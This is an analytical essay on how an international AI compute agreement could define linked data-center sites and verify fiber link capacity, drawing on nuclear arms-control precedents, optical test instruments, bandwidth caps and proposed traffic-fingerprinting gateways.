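An agreement that limits AI computing at each site needs a rule for deciding when two linked sites count as one. Negotiators could ban physical links, limit a link's potential capacity, limit its lit capacity, or cap the data that may leave each site. Whether the same two data centers count as one site depends on which rule they choose.

Suppose the agreement allows 8,000 AI chips per site, and two sites 60 kilometers apart have 5,000 each. They comply if counted as separate sites but not if counted as one. A cable with 864 strands, or 432 pairs, connects them. The owner has lit two pairs, with a single 400-gigabit channel on each. The multiplexers have 64 slots per pair, each wide enough for an 800-gigabit channel.

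Suppose also that two sites count as one if the capacity between them exceeds 1 terabit per second. At that rate, exchanging the gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 32 seconds, so sites that compute for 5 seconds per step would spend most of their time waiting.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Limit | Do the sites count as one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on physical links | One cable | 1 link | 0 links | Yes |
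| Limit on potential capacity | 432 pairs × 64 channels × 800 gigabits per second | 22,118 terabits per second | 1 terabit per second | Yes |
| Limit on lit capacity | 2 pairs × 1 channel × 400 gigabits per second | 0.8 terabits per second | 1 terabit per second | No |
| Cap at each site's boundary | Setting of the device | 0.01 terabits per second | 0.01 terabits per second | No, once the devices are in place |

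### A ban on physical links

A ban on links works only if the agreement defines a link. If a link is an unbroken fiber path, the owner can comply by unplugging a patch cord in one building, and can plug it back in within minutes. If a link is any cable that a technician could connect, almost any two data centers in a city would count as linked, because carriers' cables meet in the same manholes. Two sites can also reach each other through the internet. Banning these indirect paths would outlaw every data center with customers, but allowing them would let the sites exchange data through a third building.

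An owner who used the cable only for nightly backups would break the ban, as would one who trained a model over it.

A ban can give inspectors plenty of time to notice a replacement cable. If the owner had to pull the cable out of its duct, installing a new one would take four to six weeks and bring crews to about 30 access points. This assumes that no other cable runs between the sites.

### A limit on potential capacity

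No threshold for potential capacity can separate harmless links from dangerous ones, because one fiber pair is enough for a lot of training. One pair can carry 51.2 terabits per second, so any fiber connection would break a limit of 1 terabit per second. The owner could remove 431 of the 432 pairs and still have 51 times the limit. Raising the limit to 60 terabits per second would allow sites with a single pair, but they could then light that pair fully and exchange the same gradient in 0.6 seconds.

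The figure would also rise as transponders improved, so an owner could exceed the limit without changing anything. At the laboratory record of 450 terabits per second, the same cable would have a potential capacity of 194 petabits per second instead of 22.

Potential capacity is still useful as an upper bound, because inspectors can estimate it from the number of strands without access to the equipment. But if the route has a spare duct, adding a second cable with 1,728 strands would triple the bound within weeks.

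### A limit on lit capacity

The two sites comply with this limit because they can exchange only 0.8 terabits per second today. Cloud companies are the owners most likely to break it innocently, because they copy customers' data between neighboring data centers. In the example from Dukic and colleagues, one data center needed 160 terabits per second of capacity to the outside.

The limit would miss training in which sites rarely exchange results, and it would do little to slow the training of smaller models. A model with 200 billion parameters has a gradient a tenth as large as that of a model with 2 trillion, and the sites could exchange it in about 3 seconds.

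A limit on each link would also weaken as the number of sites grew. Twenty sites have 190 possible links. If each link could carry 1 terabit per second, the sites could spread the larger model's exchange over all 190 and finish in about 3 seconds instead of 32. Negotiators could avoid this by limiting the total across each site's links.

Exceeding the limit takes very little work. A third 400-gigabit channel would bring the link to 1.2 terabits per second, and an engineer could switch it on in minutes if the modules were already in their slots. Filling both pairs with 800-gigabit channels would take 256 modules and a few days, and would raise lit capacity to 102.4 terabits per second, 128 times the starting figure.

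### A cap at each site's boundary

With a cap at the boundary, the fiber in the ground no longer matters, because all data leaving the site's AI equipment passes through a device that limits the flow to, say, 10 gigabits per second. At that rate, sending the gradient of the 2-trillion-parameter model would take 53 minutes.

Running a model for customers (inference) needs far less bandwidth because text is compact. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates that a chip running one large model handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes each. For 5,000 chips, that comes to 0.8 gigabits per second, well under the cap.

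The cap would mainly hurt innocent sites that keep AI chips alongside storage or video services, whose ordinary traffic can far exceed 10 gigabits per second. Their owners would have to separate the chips from the other equipment. The cap would not cover traffic that bypasses the device, such as through an undeclared cable entry or a radio link. It would also permit some training in which sites rarely exchange data, since Google's test across four regions used even slower connections.

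A technician could undo the cap by moving a few patch cords, perhaps in less than an hour. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge this weakness in limits that depend on networking equipment. They note that a country could easily drop such a limit if its domestic priorities changed, as the United States did when it left the nuclear deal with Iran. They also see this as an advantage, because governments could relax the limit if large training runs became safe.

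### The case for checking the ends

The argument for limiting lit capacity or capping the boundary has three steps:

1. Nearly every large data center is near dark fiber, so a rule that counts fiber would catch almost all of them.
2. The equipment at the ends of a link determines how much the link can carry.
3. Inspectors should therefore check the ends.

The evidence that dark fiber is nearly everywhere is mostly indirect. Data centers cannot operate without fiber, and builders usually lay more strands than they need. A proper test would measure the distance from each data center to the nearest unused strand, but carriers treat that information as a trade secret. A remote site could lack dark fiber if other buyers have taken every strand on its route. Still, a single pair of strands, dark or lit, is enough to exceed a 1-terabit limit on potential capacity, because potential capacity includes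 both.

The claim about equipment is right for a 60-kilometer link if the cable has spare strands. On longer routes, inspectors can also check the amplifier huts.

The conclusion is harder to put into practice, because inspectors need to know that a building exists and get permission to enter it before they can count its transponders. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. Both sites in the example are below that size. Inspecting a declared site can expose its link to a hidden one. If both sites were hidden, inspectors would have nowhere to apply a limit on lit capacity or a cap at the boundary.

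### Changes between inspections

Lit capacity can change much faster than inspectors return. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty under which governments would update a register of their AI chips every 90 days. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organization. If inspectors checked the two sites on the same schedule, the owner could fill both pairs just after one visit and empty them just before the next. The sites could then exchange data quickly for more than 80 days, nearly as long as the 100-day training run in Epoch AI's design.

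Inspectors can supplement visits with seals and cameras. In the example, 860 of the 864 strands are dark, and in each building they would normally end at a few panels. Inspectors could seal those panels and the 126 empty multiplexer slots, and point cameras at both. The owner could then add a channel only by breaking a seal. Inspectors could also count the modules in the storeroom. A site with two channels in use might reasonably keep one or two spares, but the owner would need to explain a shelf of 100. An owner without spares might wait a long time for new modules during the current shortage.

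An engineer can light a channel in minutes, but the violation it makes possible, a large training run, would take weeks or months. If camera footage showed the change within five days, a 100-day run would be at most 5 percent complete.

Seals are less practical at a busy site, where engineers replace failed modules and may need dark strands immediately after an excavator cuts a cable. The agreement would have to let them break a seal first and explain afterwards. A site with hundreds of channels to many destinations could also redirect some channels to the other AI site without installing anything. A cap on everything that leaves the site avoids this problem because it applies regardless of destination.

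### How nuclear treaties counted warheads

Nuclear negotiators had to make a similar choice between counting what a missile could carry and what it did carry. START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, counted each missile of an existing type as carrying a fixed number of warheads, even if it carried fewer. For a new type, the number was generally the largest that the country had flight-tested on it, according to the treaty text published by the US State Department as *START Treaty*.

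START I applied its warhead numbers only to deployed missiles. The closest equivalent for fiber is equipped capacity. An agreement could count only the fiber pairs with terminal equipment and treat each as full. The two sites would then have 102.4 terabits per second, far less than the cable's potential capacity but still over the limit.

START I let a country reduce the number of warheads counted for some missile types, under strict conditions. For the American Minuteman III, and for any other type whose count fell by more than two, the country had to destroy the warhead platform and install a new one. The owner of the two sites could do something similar by destroying the 64-slot multiplexers and installing filters that pass only one 400-gigabit channel per pair. Equipped capacity would fall to 0.8 terabits per second, the same as lit capacity, and adding a third channel would require new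 hardware.

In 2010 the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty on strategic arms. It limited each country to 1,550 warheads, counting those actually on deployed missiles, and let inspectors visit bases to confirm the declared numbers. A limit on lit capacity would work in much the same way.

New START needed a different counting rule for bombers because, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, an official American commentary, explains, neither country kept nuclear weapons on them from day to day. Counting the weapons on board would have given zero, so the negotiators counted one warhead per bomber. A fiber pair whose transponders happen to be off during an inspection would also count as zero if inspectors counted only the capacity in use. An agreement could instead count every such pair at some minimum capacity.

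The commentary also describes an earlier treaty, from 2002, that let each country count its deployed warheads in its own way. Similar freedom would be worse for fiber, because one owner could report lit capacity and another could report average traffic.

If a treaty limits only deployed weapons, a country can keep others in reserve and deploy them quickly. New START therefore set a limit of 700 on deployed missiles and bombers and another of 800 on missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. The United States and Russia also agreed to ban systems for "rapid reload" of missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. An agreement on fiber could similarly set one limit on lit capacity and a higher one on equipped capacity, and ban installed modules that are switched off.

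Shortly before New START expired in February 2026, Knox (2026) estimated in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* that American and Russian deployed forces could double within a few years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Expiration of US-Russia Agreement Could Trigger Rapid, Dangerous Nuclear Arms Race*, the United States could add 480 weapons at bomber bases within weeks, almost 1,000 on submarines within months, and 400 on land-based missiles within years.

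Fiber capacity can grow far more quickly, since the owner of the two sites could multiply it by 128 in a few days. New START gave a country five days to report that it had removed a missile from its launcher, which would be slow by comparison. Occasional inspections suited weapons that take weeks or months to load, but a limit on lit capacity would need something closer to continuous monitoring.

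The Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that the loss of information after New START encourages each country to plan for the worst. If an AI agreement collapsed, governments would also lose their figures for lit capacity, and might assume that rivals were using all their fiber.

### What AI verification proposals say about links

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that five include restrictions on bandwidth or delay. They classify these restrictions as controls on hardware in facilities that inspectors already monitor. None of the proposals discussed here appears to limit dark fiber strands or potential capacity.

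The MIRI draft comes closest to a rule about links between sites. Scher and colleagues treat a group of chips as one cluster if the chips are in the same place, if the total bandwidth between separate machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if the chips are networked to work together. Any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. The register would list how many chips each cluster has and how they are connected.

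At 800 gigabits per second, the link between the two example sites is 32 times that threshold, so they would count as one cluster. This would change little, because each site already has over 300 times as many chips as an unmonitored group is allowed to have. The bandwidth threshold matters much more for small groups. Two offices with 12 chips each could stay outside the monitoring system only if the link between them was below the threshold.

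The authors chose 25 gigabits per second because internet connections outside data centers are slower than that, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. They describe the draft's numbers as guesses that need further study. The definition does not specify whether an installed link counts when it is switched off. If it does, a pair of dark strands with idle modules on the ends could make the two offices count as one cluster.

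The bandwidth rule that Scher and Thiergart suggest for groups of 128 chips would set a much lower cap, 1 megabit per second. They calculated that a group training a 405-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way has to send 131 gigabytes per second, while inference needs about 85 kilobytes per second. Even if other methods cut the data needed for training by a factor of 10,000, the cap would make training about 100 times too slow while still allowing inference.

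The cap would use a physical switch with a slow setting and a fast one. Inspectors could check the switch's position in person or by camera without learning anything about the model or its data. The fast setting is needed because loading the model at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing it occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent ways to check compliance, including devices that intercept data between chips, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers. They want to verify that nobody is hiding data centers or large, decentralized collections of chips that could be used to break the rules. They note that whistleblower programs depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Staff could therefore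 be a good source of information about a new cable, which takes many people to install, but would be a poorer one about a short link that needs only a few more modules.

### MIRI's prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Aaron Scher of MIRI, built a small working version of a bandwidth limit. They installed monitoring software on two machines in one cluster and compared traffic from training with traffic from inference (generating text, images and video). A limit of 1 megabyte per second separated the two, except for a brief burst when the machines loaded a model for inference. The monitor also detected a basic version of DiLoCo, a training method in which machines rarely exchange data.

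They consider the approach promising and cheap to set up, but list several weaknesses. The owner runs the monitoring software on its own machines and could easily falsify the readings. The limit may not prevent reinforcement learning, which is largely inference, and better methods of distributed training might work within it.

The experiment also provides little evidence about whole sites, because a cap becomes less effective as it covers more chips. Inference traffic grows with the number of chips behind the cap, while the gradient stays the same size. The table is based on the researchers' estimates for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and on an assumed 10 seconds per training step.

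| Chips behind the cap | Inference traffic | Gradient traffic in each direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 1.4 megabytes per second | 134 gigabytes per second | 93,000 |
| 5,000 | 100 megabytes per second | 134 gigabytes per second | 1,300 |
| 100,000 | 2 gigabytes per second | 134 gigabytes per second | 67 |

In Google's simulation, infrequent exchanges and compression cut the bandwidth that training needed by a factor of 236. A similar reduction would still leave a gap between the bandwidth needs of training and inference at a site with 5,000 chips, but not at one with 100,000. Caps at the site boundary therefore suit small sites better, and a large site would need separate caps around smaller groups of chips inside it.

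## Finding out whether a strand is lit and how much it carries

Inspectors who can enter a data center can measure much of what is hidden from outside. Telecom technicians already use instruments that detect light in a strand, find its far end and show which channels are on it. None of these instruments works through a cable's sheath, so inspectors have to reach the individual strands, at a patch panel in a building or a splice tray in a manhole.

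In this example, the same two sites are 60 kilometers apart and joined by an 864-strand cable. The owner declares two lit pairs with one 400-gigabit channel on each, so 4 strands should carry light and 860 should be dark.

| Method | What it establishes | Access needed | Interrupts service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-on identifier | Whether a strand carries light, and in which direction | The side of a single strand | Rarely |
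| Power meter | Total strength of the light | A connector or monitoring port | Yes, unless there is a monitoring port |
| Reflectometer (OTDR) | Length, joints and far end | One end of the strand | No on a dark strand; a lit one needs a filter |
| Spectrum analyzer | Which channels are present and how wide they are | A monitoring port or tap | No |
| Passive tap | A copy of the light for other instruments | A place to insert a splitter | Briefly, during installation |
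| Transponder inventory | The highest rate the installed equipment allows | Equipment rooms and stores | No |

### Detecting light

A clip-on identifier bends a strand slightly so that a little light escapes, and a photodiode detects that light. A second detector on the other side of the bend shows which way the light is traveling, as Grozdanovic explains in *Fiber Identifier*. One such device, described in AFL's *OFI-400 Series Optical Fiber Identifiers* (2021), weighs 168 grams and runs on two AAA batteries.

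The signal on the example link would be easy to detect. If a channel starts at 1 milliwatt and loses 15 decibels over the 60 kilometers, about 32 microwatts arrive. AFL's device can detect 10 nanowatts in a bare coated strand, about 1/3,000 of that. Through the jacket of a patch cord it needs about half a microwatt, which is still well below the power that arrives.

AFL's data sheet gives a typical loss from the bend of 2.5 decibels, or 44 percent of the light, in a bare strand at 1,550 nanometers. AFL says the bend lets out too little light to affect the signal, and many links can spare 2.5 decibels. But a 40-kilometer link without amplifiers might not be able to, because the fiber alone uses 10 of the 11 decibels that the 400ZR standard allows.

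Some newer fiber tolerates tight bends, so less light escapes when an identifier bends it. An equipment distributor's representative told Grozdanovic that Fujikura's identifiers work on this kind of fiber, but did not know which subtypes they covered. Inspectors would need to test their device on a lit strand of the same type before trusting a reading of "dark".

Checking all 864 strands one at a time would take hours. AFL's device also accepts ribbons, so if the cable has ribbons of 12, an inspector could start with 72 readings and then examine only the ribbons that show light.

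An identifier gives only a rough estimate of the light's strength. A power meter is accurate to about 0.3 decibels, or 7 percent, but Grozdanovic's interviewee says using one requires a connector or a break in the link. Many amplifiers have a monitoring port that diverts a small share of the light, so it can be measured without interrupting the link.

Total power is a poor way to count channels. If every channel has the same strength, 64 of them are 18 decibels stronger than one, which any meter would show, but only 0.28 decibels stronger than 60, which is less than the meter's error. Operators can also adjust the strength of each channel, so two weak channels may look like one strong one.

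### Tracing a dark strand

For the pulse test before lighting a strand, technicians use an optical time-domain reflectometer (OTDR), which works like radar, according to FOA's *OTDR FAQS*. On the example link, light from the far end returns after about 0.6 milliseconds. The resulting graph, called a trace, slopes downward as the glass absorbs and scatters the pulse. Splices usually appear as small drops and connectors as spikes.

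The OTDR supplies its own light, so it works on a strand with no equipment attached. For an agreement on linked sites, its most useful measurement is the distance to the strand's far end. A strand that leaves the first site and ends after 5 kilometers needs another connection to reach the second, while one that ends after 60 kilometers may run all the way.

The distance is approximate. FOA's *Optical Time Domain Reflectometer (OTDR)* notes that a cable contains about 1 percent more fiber than its own length, which would be an extra 600 meters on this route. A good splice can lose too little light to show up. Joining two types of fiber can produce a false "gain" because one scatters more light back than the other. Technicians correct for this by testing from both ends and averaging the results. Using the instrument takes training, and FOA has seen misuse cost a contractor as much as $100,000.

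Two inspectors can confirm that a strand connects the two data centers by sending a test tone through it. One sends the tone, for example light that flickers 2,000 times a second, into the strand at the first site, and the other looks for it at the second site with a clip-on identifier. A length of 60 kilometers is not enough to confirm the connection, because the strand could end in a building next door to the second data center.

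Technicians can test a lit strand with an OTDR that uses a wavelength outside the traffic's range, usually 1,625 or 1,650 nanometers. A filter combines the test light with the traffic and keeps the test light out of the transmission equipment. If the link has no such filter, installing one briefly interrupts the traffic. Lightwave's *In-Service OTDR Monitoring and Mitigating the Effects of Raman Scattering*, by two employees of a test equipment maker, adds that some of the traffic's light scatters into the test band. It recommends placing the OTDR at the opposite end from the transmitter, where less of this scattered light reaches it.

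On a long route, the one-way amplifiers block scattered light from returning to the OTDR, so inspectors would have to test each section between amplifier huts separately. The 60-kilometer link has no huts, so one OTDR can test all of it.

### Counting channels

A spectrum analyzer plots the strength of light at each wavelength. Each channel appears as a hump, so the channels can be counted without decoding any data. *Performance Monitoring for Live Systems with Soft FEC and Multilevel Modulation* (2019) lists spectrum analysis among the key ways to determine the status of a system carrying live traffic, when nobody at the receiving end knows which bits to expect.

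The width of a hump indicates how many symbols the channel sends per second, but the data rate also depends on how many bits each symbol carries. At 118 billion symbols per second, a channel carries about 400 gigabits per second with four states per polarization and about 800 with sixteen, after allowing for error correction, and the hump is equally wide in both cases. On the example link, using four states would keep lit capacity at 0.8 terabits per second, and using sixteen would double it to 1.6, above the limit of 1 terabit per second.

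A coherent receiver can distinguish these formats. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying modulation formats using integrated clustering algorithm*, grouped received symbols into clusters and identified five formats with 100 percent accuracy in simulation. The simulated signal ran at 28 billion symbols per second, about a quarter of the speed of the fastest modules in the example.

Even a correctly identified modulation format may give only an upper bound on a channel's data rate. Many transponders now use some states more often than others, which lowers the data rate but makes the signal more resistant to noise. *Implementing Digital Twin in Field-Deployed Optical Networks* (2023) describes channels with sixteen states per polarization and 91.6 billion symbols per second. Each would carry 733 gigabits per second before error correction if it used all the states equally, but the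 actual rate was 400 gigabits per second.

### Copying the light

A passive tap is a glass splitter that sends most of the light on to its destination and a small share to a monitor. It needs no power and cannot alter the data. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated in April 2026, considers splitters that divert 10 percent or 5 percent of the light. Diverting 10 percent weakens the working signal by about half a decibel, and diverting 5 percent weakens it by about a quarter of a decibel. The joints add small losses in both cases.

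These losses matter most on short links inside data centers, which often have little light to spare. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's network showing that some links already run close to the limit, and concludes that even half a decibel of extra loss would measurably increase failures across a large fleet. On a link between two sites, inspectors could put the splitter just after the receiving amplifier, where the light is much stronger.

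Inserting the splitter interrupts traffic on the strand for a few minutes. If the owner has two lit pairs, traffic can move to one while technicians work on the other. The splitter can then feed a spectrum analyzer permanently.

Encryption does not hide a channel's data rate, because the transponder sends the same number of symbols per second whether or not the data is encrypted. It also sends at that rate when idle, so inspectors can use the light to measure lit capacity but not traffic. To measure traffic, they need to count packets on the building's side of the transponder. They can still do this with ordinary internet encryption, which scrambles the contents of packets but leaves their sizes visible.

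### Counting transponders

Inspectors can get an upper bound on lit capacity without any optical measurement by multiplying the number of transponders at one end by the highest rate each model can reach. The example link has two transponders at each site, so if they are 400-gigabit models, the link cannot exceed 0.8 terabits per second without new hardware.

Inspectors can learn more about capacity from a module's model than from its current setting. In *Distributed Fiber Monitoring on a Coherent DSP ASIC*, Sasai, Nakajima and colleagues (2026) tested an 800-gigabit module from the Japanese carrier NTT that can also run at 400. Inspectors would have to count it at 800 even when it is running at 400, because the owner could switch to the higher rate at any time.

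Modules can also help show where a link goes. Different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds, which spreads out each symbol, and the receiver measures this spread to correct it. Sasai and colleagues note that current modules report the total spread. Standard fiber adds about 17 picoseconds per nanometer of spectrum for every kilometer, so a reading of 1,020 picoseconds per nanometer would suggest about 60 kilometers of fiber. If the owner says a module serves an office 10 kilometers away, the reading should be near 170.

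NTT's module also estimates the strength of the light at points along the route. Strong light distorts the signal, and because the symbols spread as they travel, the distortion has a different signature depending on where it occurs. The module reconstructs the data that the far end sent, calculates how distortion at each point would have changed it, and finds the pattern of strengths that best matches the signal it received.

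Sasai and colleagues tested this over links of up to 1,005 kilometers, with an estimate every 2.1 kilometers, and found several places where the light was abnormally weak. The measurement did not detectably affect signal quality or power use, and it worked with transmitters from other manufacturers. Because it uses light traveling forward, it also works through amplifiers, unlike an OTDR. An inspector could compare the result with the declared positions of the huts. The module does the calculation itself, so the owner does not have to export a raw copy of the signal that might expose sensitive data.

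However, these readings come from the owner's equipment. Inspectors would have to either trust the module and its software or use their own module to read a copy of the light from a tap.

### Light without data

A lit strand may carry no data, for example because it is used for sensing. In fiber sensing, an instrument sends laser light down a strand and detects vibrations by measuring tiny changes in the light that scatters back. Researchers have used this method to follow road traffic and record earthquakes. *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks* (Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one instrument can monitor more than 100 kilometers of fiber without amplifiers, taking measurements about a meter apart.

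Sensing is easiest on dark strands, but it can also share a strand with data. Awwad and colleagues describe a test over 80 kilometers in which a sensing signal weaker than 1 milliwatt ran within 2 gigahertz of the neighboring data channels without affecting them. An identifier would show light even in a strand used only for sensing. An inspector could find out whether the strand also carries data by following it to both ends, since a sensing system has an instrument at one end and needs no transponder at the other.

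Light in a strand can also come from line monitoring, in which a permanently installed OTDR sends pulses into the strand to find damage early. Its test wavelengths would stand out on a spectrum analyzer because they lie outside the usual data channels.

The hardest case is the artificial noise that systems such as Ciena's put into empty channels. Saber and Jiang (2026), in *Wideband AR-HCF Transmission Under Variable Network Traffic*, explain that adding or removing channels changes the interference among the remaining ones and the load on the amplifiers. In their model of a 960-kilometer link with 96 channels of ordinary fiber, removing 80 percent of the channels changed the signal-to-noise ratio of a remaining one by as much as 1.5 decibels. Operators commonly fill empty channels with noise to avoid such changes.

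*Implementing Digital Twin in Field-Deployed Optical Networks* describes a working 469-kilometer link, run by the carrier China Unicom, on which all 96 channels contained light but only five had 400-gigabit transponders. Counting every channel as data would give an estimate of 38.4 terabits per second, but the five channels with transponders could carry only 2 terabits per second.

A spectrum analyzer may not distinguish data channels from noise, because operators can shape the noise to the width of a real channel. *Employing Channel Probing to Derive End-of-Life Service Margins for Optical Spectrum Services* (2023) describes a test on HEAnet, the Irish research and education network, in which a 75-gigahertz block of noise ran beside three 200-gigabit signals of similar width. A coherent receiver can distinguish the two, because noise contains no regular symbols for it to lock onto. Counting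 transponders is simpler. China Unicom's link had five at each end, so at most five channels could have carried data.

This problem may shrink if hollow-core fiber becomes common. In Saber and Jiang's model, the same loss of channels changed the signal-to-noise ratio by less than 0.002 decibels in hollow-core fiber at the same launch power. Operators would therefore have less reason to add noise, though they would still need fast amplifier controls to handle sudden changes.

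### Keeping a measurement current

Unannounced visits are better than scheduled ones because an owner can light channels between inspections. If the owner ran extra channels for 80 days out of every 90, an inspector who came on a random day would have an 89 percent chance of arriving on one of those days. But the owner could still switch the channels off in the minutes before the inspector reached the equipment. The 256 modules needed to fill both pairs would be harder to remove in time, so a surprise visit should include an inventory as well as a measurement.

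Seals on the panels of dark strands can be passive or electronic. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has introduced a passive seal of aluminum and polycarbonate that needs no tools or batteries. Its parts carry unique patterns that inspectors can check on site, whereas the older metal seals had to go back to a laboratory. A passive seal would show that someone had opened a panel since the last visit, but not when or for how long. Electronic seals can record the time and send an alert. Some pass light through a loop of fiber, and opening the loop interrupts the light.

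Sealing whole panels takes far fewer seals than sealing every connector. The dark strands in the example cable have 1,720 connectors. The IAEA has reported using more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and that many would cover the dark strands' connectors in only 13 such cables.

Permanent monitoring detects changes as they happen. Telecom companies increasingly monitor all the fibers in a cable, dark or lit, to find faults quickly, according to Lightwave. The ITU's *Optical fibre outside plant maintenance support, monitoring and testing system* notes that testing dark strands indicates the condition of the lit ones, since damage to a cable tends to affect them all. Inferring the condition of one strand from another is useful for repairs but does not help an inspector, who needs to know about each strand separately.

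For the example link, inspectors could plug all 860 dark strands into optical switches that connect each in turn to one OTDR. At a minute per strand, a full round would take about 14 hours. Cankaya estimates $10,000 to $15,000 for a switch with 256 ports, so the four they need would cost $40,000 to $60,000. While a strand is plugged into the inspectors' switch, it cannot be plugged into a transponder, and a change at its far end would probably alter the trace. Simple light detectors could pick up incoming signals between rounds.

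Inspectors could also use one strand to detect vibrations from crews working on the cable. The 60-kilometer route suits this because it has no amplifiers. The results would take some skill to interpret. In a field trial in Lannion, France, Awwad and colleagues found that about 60 meters of cable lying on the ground picked up vibrations much less consistently than the buried part.

Electronic seals are probably the best compromise for panels that engineers seldom open, since the owner may need the spare strands in an emergency. Continuous measurement makes more sense for lit strands, because a change of setting could double their capacity without anyone touching a connector.

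### Recording what crosses the boundary

Two related designs would monitor a site's outside connections continuously without revealing the data to inspectors. Both rely on hashes, short codes calculated from data. Anyone with the data can recalculate its hash, but nobody can feasibly work backward from a hash to long, unpredictable data.

In Cankaya's design, network taps at the site's boundary would divide all traffic into pieces, hash each one and record the time. The operator would keep the original data. Inspectors could later pick a hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure computing cluster, which would check it against what the operator had declared. If two sites exchanged gradients for an undeclared training run, the taps would have recorded the gradients' hashes, and the operator could not produce innocent data that matched them.

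The amount of traffic may be modest. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 AI chips serving customers sends out less than 1 gigabit per second, even with about 250 bytes of formatting around every token. For a site with 200,000 chips, this comes to roughly 600 gigabits per second. To be safe, the cost estimate assumes 100 times as much:

60 terabits per second ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 150 programmable chips

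150 × $5,000 + 300 transceivers × $450 = $885,000

This is about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Colossus 1, a data center of that size. At the same prices, monitoring the example link's 0.8 terabits per second would take two programmable chips and four transceivers at each site, for $11,800. These figures cover materials only, not physical security or installation.

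### The Oxford gateway

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a more detailed design, called a Secure Gateway Device, in April 2026 (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). All traffic between the AI chips and the outside world would pass through the device, normally at a point where the operator has already removed the internet encryption.

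The gateway would first replace parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, because these could carry hidden messages. It would use random numbers that the operator and inspectors generate together, so that neither can control them. Then it would hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, which would remove most of the information their timing could carry. Finally, it would hash the contents and send only the hashes to the inspectors over a separate fiber.

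An operator might fear that the device was also sending out trade secrets, so a passive splitter on the inspectors' fiber would give the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The operator could recalculate each hash from its own data and confirm that nothing else had been added. Neither side would need to trust the other's processors, so rival governments would not have to find a chip supplier they both accept.

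Hashes of very short messages would give little protection. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, inspectors could calculate the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or calculating one hash over many packets.

The operator would also have to store its outgoing data. One estimate for a site with 100,000 chips working at full capacity is 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. This is meant as a pessimistic upper bound, since most of the data is repetitive formatting.

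Some hidden communication would remain possible, mainly because AI models do not always produce exactly the same output from the same input. In the worst case, a site with 200,000 chips could send out about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in under three days. That rate would be of little use for ordinary training across sites, because exchanging the gradient of a 2-trillion-parameter model once would take more than nine days.

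### What exists and how far it scales

Nobody has published a hardware test of either complete design. Cankaya and colleagues wrote a software simulation of the gateway that processed about 39 megabits per second. A typical outside link at a data center runs at 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times faster. They note that other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and they expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

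Many of the parts are already in commercial use. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange, which uses dozens of network taps with programmable chips to record trades with precise times. Like treaty inspectors, stock exchanges need complete records of traffic from people who may want to hide something. But an exchange controls its own building, while inspectors would not control a rival country's data center. Baker and colleagues warn that many technologies for verifying AI agreements still need to be built and tested against determined attempts to defeat them.

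Like a bandwidth cap, both designs work only if no data can leave the site by another path. Even with a perfect gateway, inspectors would need to trace the other strands with the instruments technicians carry today.

Recording everything becomes impractical on a link with hundreds of lit strands. Epoch AI's design has 120 pairs that can carry a total of 6,144 terabits per second in each direction. At Cankaya's prices, enough taps for that rate would cost about $91 million per link, or about 1 percent of the cost of a data center like Colossus 1. Storage would be the larger obstacle. Even at the 4 percent average use in Epoch AI's design, the operator would have to store about 31 terabytes every second, enough to fill more than one of the 28-terabyte drives in the Oxford estimate.

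Cankaya reaches a similar conclusion about the fast connections inside data centers, and proposes random sampling instead. Every fiber would have a splitter, and an optical switch would connect one fiber at a time to a shared recorder, in an order the operator could not predict. A sampler for 256 fibers, each carrying 400 gigabits per second, would cost about $25,000. Covering the outgoing data on 120 full pairs before it reached the transponders would take 60 samplers, or about $1.5 million per site.

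Even a small sample can be useful, because a fragment of a gradient is almost impossible to confuse with anything else, and the cluster can check whether it came from a declared training run. To enforce a limit on lit capacity, inspectors do not need to record any contents. One spectrum analyzer behind a 256-port switch, spending one second on each strand, could check all 240 strands of the same link in four minutes. Inspectors could then count the transponders to determine how many of the channels could be real.
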